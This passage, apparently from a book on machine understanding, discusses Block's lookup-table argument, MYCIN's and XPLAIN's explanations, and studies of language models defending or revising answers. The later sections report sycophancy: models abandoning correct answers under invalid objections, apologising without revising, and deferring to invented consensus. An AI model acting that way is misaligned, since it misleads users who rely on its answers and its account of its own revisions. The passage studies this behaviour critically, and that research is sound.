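1. They fix the length of the examination at one hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so there is a finite number of conversations that two people could type in an hour.
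2. They list all these conversations and keep the ones in which the machine's side is sensible. To make the replies convincing, they imagine what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. When the examiner types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A. It picks one at random and types the second sentence, B.
4. When the examiner types another sentence, C, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

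In a tidier version, the programmers store a branching tree with a single reply at each point. Suppose that Aunt Bertha is a little shaky on prime numbers. Part of the tree might look like this:

| What the examiner has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| "Is 51 prime?" | "Yes." |
| "Is 51 prime?" and then "Why?" | "I can't think of anything that divides it." |
| "Is 51 prime?" and then "But 3 times 17 is 51." | "So it is. Then it isn't prime." |
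| "Is 51 prime?" and then "But 3 times 19 is 51." | "No, that's 57." |

Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it gives a reason, accepts a good correction and rejects a bad one. If the programmers have done their work well, it will respond this way to anything the examiner could type in an hour.

Nobody could build it. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, the number of possible conversations is:

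(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The tree is smaller than the set of all possible hundred-sentence conversations, because it branches only where the examiner types something. But if half of the sentences are the examiner's, it still has about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, branches, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block thinks the size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a single possible case is enough to refute such a claim, even if the laws of physics rule the case out. His topic is intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, but the example applies just as well to content.

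He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other, so both face brilliant play that is not his own. Tom did much the same when he copied "No" from Nora's paper. If the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. A two-way radio also passes on other people's wit, but the machine differs because its programmers never hear the questions and may have died years before.

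So the machine's replies have content, but that content is derived, like that of the sentences in a printed encyclopedia. Copying does not fully explain why the machine is unintelligent, since Block adds in a note that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent. The problem is that so little happens between the question and the reply.

### Stored replies and sensitivity

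A defender of the test can say that the machine never met the test's conditions. The test requires an agent that would withdraw a statement on learning that it is false, and this machine doesn't learn anything. It types "So it is" because those words are stored at that point in the tree, and the product of 3 and 17 doesn't affect what it types.

Suppose a programmer swaps the last two replies in the table. The machine will now reject 3 times 17 and accept 3 times 19, but its other replies will stay the same. If Nora came to believe that 3 times 19 is 51, she would soon run into a conflict, because she also believes that 3 times 20 is 60 and that taking away 3 leaves 57. By contrast, no reply in the table supports or conflicts with any other. So the machine isn't sensitive to correctness conditions, although the programmers were when they wrote the replies.

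I think this reply is right, but it changes the test. An examiner can't swap entries by asking questions, and the unaltered machine is disposed to respond to every question as a sensitive speaker would. If sensitivity is just a disposition to produce the right words, the machine has it, and the constitutive reading is false. To exclude the machine, the defender must add that the agent has to withdraw the statement because it has recognized what is wrong with it.

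Block would regard this as agreeing with him. He defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. The processing need not be like ours. He would count Martians as intelligent if they talked and traded with us as humans do, even if their minds worked quite differently.

His machine therefore shows that performance is not sufficient, and it refutes any constitutive reading on which sensitivity consists only in performance. It does not refute a constitutive reading on which sensitivity also depends on how the answers are produced. But on that reading, even thorough questioning can leave something to find out, so the test loses one of its attractions.

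Giving the machine a body would not help. Block points out that a creature's eyes might work like a film camera, delivering a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of such series could occur in an hour, so programmers could in principle store a movement for each one. The robot would have causal links to hamburgers but would still look up every movement.

### What a real pass would show

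On the evidential reading, a machine that nobody could build is much less of a threat to the test. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* reports Copeland's suggestion that Turing's remarks in a 1952 broadcast point to this answer, since practical limits on storage rule such machines out. Shieber develops the answer in detail. He grants that Block's machine is logically possible, so no examination could strictly *prove* intelligence, and asks how strong the evidence could be.

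His model is the interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering randomly chosen questions. Any one answer may be a lucky guess. But if each guess has an even chance of being right, the chance of *k* correct guesses in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, which soon becomes negligible as *k* grows.

Shieber applies similar reasoning to a general ability. Suppose that a machine can answer fewer than half of all possible questions properly. The probability that it will nevertheless answer more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen questions is less than:

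e^(−k/16).

The chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Human examiners don't choose at random from all possible questions, so these figures don't apply directly to a real examination, but they show how quickly luck becomes an implausible explanation as the number of questions grows.

Block's machine has a reply to everything, so it doesn't need luck, but its size rules it out. At 200 words a minute, five characters a word and a conservative estimate of one bit of information per character, a conversation adds nearly 17 bits every second. The number of possible conversations therefore multiplies by about 100,000 every second and reaches 10⁸⁰ after about sixteen seconds.

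Shieber first estimated that even a machine the size of the universe would run out of stored replies in less than a minute. In *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines* (2014), he also accounts for the time signals take to cross such a large memory. He puts the revised limit at no more than a few seconds in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

If a real machine got through an hour of searching questions, we could therefore be sure that it wasn't looking up complete conversations. P(pass | lookup) is practically zero. But the ratio in the evidential reading depends on P(pass | no content), which also covers every other way of answering well without meaning anything. So Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument.

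Simple tricks are one of those other ways. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It looked for key words, so any remark containing "father" might get a stock question about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block suggests that a modest tree of stored replies combined with such tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble in long conversations. An examiner therefore has good reason to ask for justifications and offer false corrections, as in the example of 51, because stock questions won't deal with those.

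A detailed simulation is a harder case because Shieber's calculation doesn't exclude it. Such a machine needn't become unmanageably large as the conversation gets longer. Block imagines a robot that contains a full description of your psychology and uses it to work out what you would say. A tiny person inside the robot, who speaks only Chinese, could do this work. Asked for your favourite philosopher, he would deduce from a manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", without understanding the question or the answer.

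Block called the simulation only "arguably" unintelligent, and Shieber says that Block later thought even this went too far. An objection by William Lycan, which Block mentions in discussing another of his examples, a robot run by tiny people inside it, supports this retreat. If you were the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, you would see molecules bouncing about and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience. A tiny person's view of the robot is no more reliable than this, and neither is the man's view of the Chinese room.

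Many machines are possible between the lookup table and the complete simulation, including ones that condense a vast number of people's answers into a memory of ordinary size. Such a machine might produce an answer by one process and justify it by another, unconnected one. An examiner who hears only the replies may find this very hard to detect, and seeing the steps that led to the answer would help.

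## MYCIN, a medical program that could answer "why?"

MYCIN was a program that doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University developed in the 1970s. It recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood, and later treatments for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A doctor answered its questions about a patient, and could stop at any point to ask why a piece of information was needed or how the program had reached a conclusion. Unlike Turing's machine and Searle's room, MYCIN was real, and its builders could print out its rules.

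### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules that specialists had supplied. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example that amounts to this:

If the organism is gram-negative and round, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

Gram-negative bacteria don't keep the purple dye in a standard laboratory stain. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. Certainty could build up from several sources. In one consultation, the user suggested with a certainty of 0.3 that an organism was *E. coli*, and three rules then raised the figure to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. MYCIN also gave *Bacteroides* 0.7 for the same organism. These figures can't be ordinary probabilities, because the probabilities of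 rival identities can't add up to more than 1.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up the rules that could meet that goal and tried them one by one. If a rule had a condition the program hadn't yet checked, checking it became a new goal, with rules of its own. When no rule could help, the program prompted the doctor for the information.

In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped and can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, rule 37 gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

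The user types WHY again, and MYCIN answers that it needs the category to identify the organism using rule 3. The user then asks how it knew the organism could grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN cites rule 27, which gave that conclusion 0.8 and the main alternative 0.2. Finally, the user asks how it knew the organism was gram-negative. MYCIN replies, "You said so," and gives the number of the question.

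MYCIN could give these answers because it recorded each consultation as a tree. The tree linked each goal to the rules the program had tried for it and the new goals those rules had led to. To answer WHY, the program went up the tree to the goal that the requested information would serve. To answer HOW, it went down to the rules or replies that had settled a condition. It then filled in English templates with what it found. It could also explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it cited a rule that required a round organism, and on further questioning it added that this one was definitely a rod.

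The explanations therefore reported steps that MYCIN had taken, whereas people and language models sometimes give reasons that played no part in their answers. But programmers had built their own understanding of how MYCIN selected and applied rules into the explanation software. If someone had changed the selection procedure without updating that software, some explanations would have become false.

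### Ten patients with meningitis

Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the quality of MYCIN's prescriptions in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a junior hospital doctor) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries, and so did MYCIN. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions for each case.

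Eight specialists from other institutions then judged whether each prescription was equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They didn't know who had written the prescriptions, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases (of 10) accepted by most evaluators | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
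|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, though the best of the Stanford specialists came close with 62.5 per cent. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than that specialist rather than about as good. The evaluators also disagreed. In one case, four of them would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug too and rejected MYCIN's prescription.

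MYCIN was therefore a reliable responder, and an unusually good one. But the evaluators judged only the prescriptions, so a program that couldn't explain anything could have earned the same score. The medical student did much worse, yet could presumably have said far more than MYCIN about what meningitis is.

### What the tetracycline rule left out

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, wanted to use the rules to teach medical students. One of the simplest puzzled him: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. He also wondered how MYCIN could understand the rule, and how the program could be reasoning if it didn't.

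MYCIN treated WHY as a request for the rule that needed a piece of information and the goal that the rule served. It could cite its rule about tetracycline, but it couldn't give the reason for the rule, because nobody had put the reason into the program. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains that tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, and people don't want black teeth.

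Retracing the steps to an answer is therefore different from justifying the rules behind them. Nora retraces her steps when she says that she divided 91 by 7 and got 13. She justifies the rule she used when she explains why a number with such a divisor can't be prime. Many of us can say that we turned a fraction upside down to divide by it, but can't explain why that works.

Clancey found other gaps. The rules never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. If MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, the only reason might be that somebody had entered the alcoholism rule first. The certainty factors in many rules mixed how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment, so a doctor who saw "0.8" couldn't learn from MYCIN how much of it was likelihood.

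MYCIN's inability to justify its rules doesn't by itself show that the rules meant nothing to it. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they followed every day, the doctors often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they normally went through. Clancey thinks experts leave these steps out because they hardly ever change from one patient to the next. Like the chicken-sexer, the doctors still knew what they meant even when they couldn't justify the rules.

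Being able to recite a justification isn't enough either. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Researchers later discredited this explanation, though it still helped students remember the rule. A student could therefore justify a sound rule by repeating a discredited explanation.

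Clancey's team also wrote a small program that printed reasons for MYCIN's forty rules about bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the normal course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. For a rule connecting alcoholism with one kind of bacterium, the printed reason was that alcoholics may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which lets the bacteria reach the lungs, and that they have low resistance to infection. These are real justifications, but they had no effect on MYCIN's diagnoses.

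### Reasons that helped to write the program

William Swartout gave reasons a larger role in his XPLAIN system, which he used to rebuild much of a program that advised on digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in large doses. When a user asked the old program why it needed the blood calcium level, it replied that it was checking sensitivity to calcium as a step towards beginning therapy. In *XPLAIN* (1983), Swartout compares such a program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

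XPLAIN began with two bodies of information. One was a model of medical facts, including that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis can all make other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The other was a set of general principles for treatment. One of them was roughly this:

If a finding F and a drug D can both contribute to the same dangerous change, check whether the patient has F. If so, reduce the dose of D; otherwise, keep it the same.

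An automatic programmer searched the model for findings that fitted the principle when D was digitalis. It found low potassium and high calcium, among others, and wrote code to check for each. Before it let two findings each reduce the dose, it also used the model to confirm that neither caused the other and that their effects were additive.

XPLAIN kept a record of this work and used it to answer questions. If a user asked why the program needed the potassium level, it gave an explanation of how low potassium and digitalis both affect the heart, and why it would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the user then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium.

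In XPLAIN, the facts that justified a check were the same ones that had led the automatic programmer to write it. This is much better than attaching a written explanation to each part of a finished program because, as Swartout points out, programmers can change the program and forget to update the text, so the explanation no longer matches the program.

### Who changed the rules

MYCIN could revise a conclusion during a consultation. After the ordinary rules had finished, it applied a few special rules that could change the results. For example, if the evidence pointed to both tuberculosis and a fungus, and there was hard data for the fungus, one of these rules excluded tuberculosis.

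People, rather than MYCIN, revised the *rules*. According to Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976), specialists in infectious disease could easily update and correct the program's knowledge. Victor Yu and Larry Fagan, who are listed first on the evaluation paper, were also mainly responsible for adding the meningitis rules, so it mattered that the evaluators were outsiders who didn't know which prescriptions were MYCIN's. A user could ask which rules MYCIN had applied and why one had failed, but none of the question types that Scott and colleagues list let the user object to a rule.

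Clancey found that the rules were not so easy to change. When he and his colleagues reorganised them for a successor called NEOMYCIN, they spent many hours with the original authors working out what the parts of each rule were for. A doctor new to the project would need to know why a complicated rule was correct before changing it.

MYCIN itself contributed little to this work, as a small discrepancy shows. Clancey's 1983 article gives the age limit for tetracycline as eight, and his 1993 article gives it as seven. MYCIN would have followed either version and cited it in the same way. To choose between them, someone has to know when children's permanent teeth are no longer at risk.

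By 1993, Clancey saw stored justifications as records of why people had designed a rule a certain way and what had been wrong with the previous version. He no longer thought of them as objective proof that the rule was correct, but they could help others improve it. With XPLAIN, people could revise the medical model and run the automatic programmer again to change the advice and the reasons together, though they still had to decide what to revise.

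### Does adding reasons help?

If somebody added Clancey's missing steps to the tetracycline rule, MYCIN could answer that the drug discolours teeth. If the user then asked why the drug does that, the program would need another stored step, and Clancey notes that the explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. This is the regress of reasons again, and it doesn't count against programs in particular, since doctors run out of reasons too.

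It matters more whether the added reasons affect treatment. Clancey describes a doctor who knows that tetracycline won't kill a young patient but the infection might, and so deliberately breaks the rule against it. The program that printed reasons for the meningitis rules could not have helped MYCIN do this, because its reasons did not influence treatment.

A program built like XPLAIN might do better. If its model included the danger of the infection, and it had a principle for weighing one harm against another, it could prescribe tetracycline and say why. Adding reasons of *this* kind does more than move the question down a level, because the program can then respond to considerations that it used to ignore. In Brandom's terms, the advice not to give tetracycline has a richer inferential role. (Searle would say that the man in the room had only received a longer rule book.)

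But the program would still depend on people for its facts. If someone mistakenly entered that *high* potassium makes digitalis more dangerous, XPLAIN would write a program that reduced the dose for the wrong patients and justify it just as fluently. The digitalis program used patients' reported responses to adjust later doses, but not to correct its model of the heart, which cardiologists had to do.

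So these programs kept their advice consistent with their rules and facts, but relied on people to keep those rules and facts consistent with medicine. That is a good reason to regard the content of the rules as derived. Clancey came to a similar view. He had labelled a printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

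The new label suits MYCIN's rules better than its conclusions. Block's machine could only repeat replies that its programmers had already thought of. When MYCIN concluded that a particular patient probably had *E. coli*, it applied the specialists' rules to facts that another doctor had typed in, and perhaps none of the specialists had drawn that conclusion themselves.

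## Language models asked to defend and revise their answers

MYCIN's users could ask why it had applied a rule, but they could not tell it that the rule was wrong. Anyone can tell a language model that it is wrong, and it will often apologise and give a new answer, which looks like revision. A model that is sensitive to correctness should give way to good objections and resist bad ones, so a model that backs down whenever someone objects is no more sensitive than one that never backs down.

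An examiner can turn this into a measurement by comparing how often a model revises its answer after a valid objection with how often it does so after an invalid one. The figures in this table are invented:

| Invented model | Revises after valid objections | Revises after invalid objections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| B | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

Model A accepts more of the valid objections than Model B, but it also accepts most of the invalid ones. Suppose each model first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and someone then makes a valid objection to every wrong answer and an invalid one to every right answer. If the models always get a wrong answer right when they revise it, Model A will correct 18 answers and spoil 56, ending up with 42 right. Model B will correct 16 and spoil 8, ending up with 88 right.

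*Wavering Oracles* (2026) defines a score of this kind:

S = U − F.

Here U is the rate at which a model switches from a wrong answer to the right one when someone suggests the right one, and F is the rate at which it abandons a right answer when someone suggests a wrong one. A model that always follows suggestions scores 0, as does one that never follows them. The two rates are worth reporting separately, because a model that accepts 70 per cent of good suggestions and no bad ones gets the same score as one that accepts all the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones.

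The two rates come from different questions, since an objection to an answer can be valid only if the answer is wrong. This matters because models seem to be less sure of their wrong answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave in more often when their original answer was wrong, and *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models more often abandoned answers they had hedged. So a model could do well by checking its work after any complaint, regardless of the complaint's content.

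In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then always gave them the same challenge, which expressed doubt but gave no reason. When it had room for a full reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right ones. The rates differ by almost 30 points, although the challenge contained no argument to understand. This is a kind of sensitivity to correctness, since Nora might also find a slip in her multiplication if her teacher merely frowned. But it doesn't show that the model can tell a good objection from a bad one.

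A better comparison would keep the objection and change the question. On a game show, a prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it is empty. The contestant should switch, because the remaining door hides the prize two times out of three. The objection that the chances are equal because two doors are left is wrong here, but it would be right if the host had opened one of the other two doors at random and it happened to be empty.

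This comparison also helps distinguish a model that has memorised an argument from one that follows it. People have explained the first version of the puzzle many times online, so a model could have memorised the answer and its defence. Such a model would probably resist the objection in both versions, while one that followed the argument would give way only in the second.

### ChatGPT under bad objections

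Early chatbots did badly against invalid objections. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) selected problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly. They had ChatGPT write a wrong solution to each, which a separate copy then defended while playing the user. The two copies argued for two rounds, and the researchers counted a failure if the copies agreed on a wrong answer at the end. They ran two conversations for each problem, one starting with the correct solution and one with the wrong one.

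ChatGPT failed in at least one of the two conversations on 41.6 per cent of the school maths problems. On thirteen other sets of problems, the figure ranged from 22.8 to 95.9 per cent. The failure rate depended on which solution came first, although the order has no bearing on which is right. On the maths problems, ChatGPT failed 36 per cent of the time when its own solution came first and 12.3 per cent when the user's did. On a set of logic problems, it failed more often when the user's solution came first.

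Uncertainty doesn't explain these failures. The researchers sampled nine more solutions to each maths problem, and ChatGPT still failed on 35.1 per cent of the problems for which all nine were correct. They also read 30 of the failed maths conversations. In half of them, ChatGPT simply agreed with the user and apologised. In nine others, it disputed something minor, such as how to round the wrong answer, and missed the error in the reasoning.

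Wang and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT learnt to apologise in training. If people reward a model for admitting its mistakes, but the model can't identify them, it may learn to admit to one whenever a user complains. Apologies are poor evidence of sensitivity to correctness conditions because raters may like a graceful apology whether or not the model was wrong.

This experiment measured only one of the two rates because all its objections were invalid. Wang and colleagues point out that a model instructed always to disagree would never fail, but it would no longer be trying to reach the right answer.

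### Advice worth no more than a coin toss

Factors other than a habit of deferring to users also distort a model's revisions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent, and let it answer again. The advice included no reasons, so the stated accuracy was the only indication of how reliable it was.

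Suppose Gemma is 80 per cent confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time says a. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the confidence that Gemma should now have in b:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

The model should become less sure of b, but it shouldn't switch. When the researchers hid Gemma's first answer from it, opposing advice reduced its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice changed it by almost exactly the right amount. Gemma should have ignored an adviser with 50 per cent accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss, but it usually switched to that adviser's answer unless its own confidence was above about 77 per cent.

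Gemma changed its mind 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 32.5 per cent when the answer was hidden. This effect disappeared when the researchers said that the displayed answer came from a different model. So Gemma kept an answer more often because it was its own, which is not a reason to think the answer correct. But people have similar biases, and we don't conclude that their answers mean nothing.

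Correctness did make a difference in an easier task, where the model had to say which of two numbers was even. The researchers sometimes replaced its displayed answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5 per cent of these wrong answers, but only 8.8 per cent of the right answers it had given itself. Apparently, a model can be quite sensitive to correctness when judging whether a number is even, yet far too suggestible when estimating the latitude of a small town.

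### The newest models

The strongest current models resist bad objections far better than ChatGPT did in 2023, at least in technical subjects. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested them on statics, the study of forces in structures such as roof trusses. The models received a student's correct work and the student's claim that it was wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the work in 98.5 per cent of cases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 96.5 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5 per cent and its Claude Opus 5 in 90.5 per cent.

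The old failure persists, though. Together, the proprietary models in that study rejected 12.4 per cent of the correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 25.5 per cent.

Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, found a much wider spread when they asked ten models about geometry and physics in pictures. A program drew the pictures and worked out the answers, so the models were unlikely to have memorised arguments about them. The researchers made false claims about the models' answers and measured how often each model abandoned a right answer. They then subtracted the rate at which the model changed its answer when asked again without any claim. The adjusted rates ranged from 6.18 to 72.8 percentage points.

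Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best at keeping its correct answers when challenged, but it also corrected its wrong answers least often, at an adjusted rate of 15.36 points. Its rates of correcting wrong answers and abandoning correct ones therefore differed by only about 9 points. Grok 4.6 kept its correct answers almost as well and corrected many more wrong ones, so it did better on this difference, which is the relevant measure for the test.

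In another experiment, the same researchers showed each model answers attributed to other models. When the answers were real, all ten models corrected some of their mistakes, and five showed no measurable tendency to abandon right answers. When the researchers invented three answers that agreed with one another, every model abandoned more right answers. Agreement among answers can therefore influence a model even without a good reason for any of them.

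*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives a further reason not to confuse firmness with good judgement. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user.) Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent of the time. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, the figures rose to 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 was less willing to change its answer, but it was not clearly better at judging whom to believe, since both models adopted the credible source's suggestion about 1.3 times as often as the user's.

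Attempts to make models firmer can easily make them worse at accepting corrections. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that training a model only to resist wrong suggestions destroyed its ability to accept right ones. Training it only to accept suggestions had the opposite effect, and training it on both worked best. Lee adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3-4B directly. One setting completely stopped it from abandoning right answers, but cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent.

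A model's manner is also a poor guide to whether it has revised its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), 58.7 per cent of replies that contained an apology maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1 per cent of replies without one. An examiner should therefore check for revision by comparing the answers before and after an objection.

### The wording of the challenge

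How often models revise their answers depends heavily on how someone challenges them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models whether they were sure changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers, while false counter-claims changed 15 to 34 per cent.

Bad arguments can mislead language models more when they are well written. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability exercises with wrong suggestions. Performance fell by 34 per cent when the suggestion came with reasoning from a model that had got the exercise wrong, but by only 11 and 7 per cent when the researchers presented the suggestion in two other ways.

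This is hard to interpret, because a model that follows arguments will sometimes follow a bad one, as people do and the parrot does not. But the models may have responded only to the length and polish of the reasoning. Researchers could test this by comparing its effect with that of an equally polished argument unrelated to the exercise.

The length allowed for a model's reply can matter even more. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), it corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers after a challenge. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2 per cent. The share of right answers it abandoned rose much less, from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. A researcher who allowed only short replies would have concluded that challenges didn't help the model, when it often lacked the room to find its mistake.

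Whether challenges help overall also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Let *a* be the share of its first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in its accuracy is:

(1 − a)c − ak.

Qwen3-4B was right 66 per cent of the time at first. With full replies, it corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 13.6 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, or about 5.7 points. If it had been right more than 76 per cent of the time at first, the same two rates would have lowered its accuracy. A fall in accuracy after challenges therefore doesn't show that a model is insensitive, since it may have had few mistakes to correct.

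Instructions can also hide a model's objections. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), each flawed engineering problem asked for four quantities, one of which had no valid answer. Under the original rules, a model could decline that quantity only by withholding the three good answers as well. Models rejected more of the flawed problems when the researchers changed the rules. When it could decline each quantity separately, Claude Opus 5 rejected 14 of them, each time declining only the faulty quantity and answering the other three correctly. A model that answers a flawed question may therefore have noticed the flaw but had no convenient way to report it.

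### Correct definitions and wrong examples

The test also asks an agent to explain what it means, and a correct definition seems to be good evidence that it can. This works for pupils because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly. If she gives the right definition, her teacher can be fairly confident that she will also write them correctly.

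Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that this inference is much less reliable for language models. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time but often failed to apply the ones they had defined, including about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example.

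When the models had to say whether something was an example of a concept, their "potemkin rate" (named after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades) was 0.55. The scale runs from 0 for perfect performance to 1 for guessing, which would be wrong half the time, so 0.55 means the models were wrong about 27.5 per cent of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues think that no human would give this combination of answers. That may be too strong, since many people can define a sonnet, write a bad one and see that it is bad. GPT-4o's last answer also shows that it could apply the concept of rhyme, though not when writing the poem.

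Inconsistent judgements are harder to excuse. The researchers had each model write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the concept applied to what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through problems at length before answering, did so about 1.5 per cent of the time. But o3-mini did badly when it had to write new questions about a topic, answer them and mark its own answers.

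All these models are now old, but *TempoBench* (2025) found a comparable gap in later ones. The later models carried out the steps of a simulation with 75.3 to 96.0 per cent accuracy. But when they had to name the conditions that had caused a result, no more than 66.1 per cent of the conditions they named were required for it. In most of their mistakes, they named too many conditions.

These results affect the evidential reading more than the constitutive one. They suggest that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a pupil. But they don't show that the models meant nothing by "haiku". Lena can make claims about red things after mastering only part of the inferential role of "red", and a model that classifies most examples correctly has mastered part of the role of "haiku".

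### One answer from Claude

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, examines a single exchange from November 2025 in which Claude Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, was asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban and favoured regulation, partly because these companions could give isolated people "genuine comfort".

Muhammad first asked Claude to think again using harsher terms, such as "commodification of intimacy". Claude adopted these terms and argued for stronger regulation, but it kept its conclusion, pointing out that we regulate social media rather than ban it. It didn't explain why regulation would still be enough if companies were exploiting lonely people.

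Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increased social withdrawal and worsened mental health. Claude agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and said a ban would become more defensible if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude mostly talked about revising its position instead of revising it.

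That seems harsh, given this exchange. Claude had only the user's word for the studies, so a conditional reply was reasonable. If it had dropped its claim at once, it would have given in to an unsupported assertion, as ChatGPT often did in 2023. Muhammad accepts that the test is narrow and that many people would have hedged too, but replies that people, unlike Claude, belong to a practice in which others can hold them to what they said. That reply depends on whether a chatbot can have commitments.

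### Proofs that a program checks

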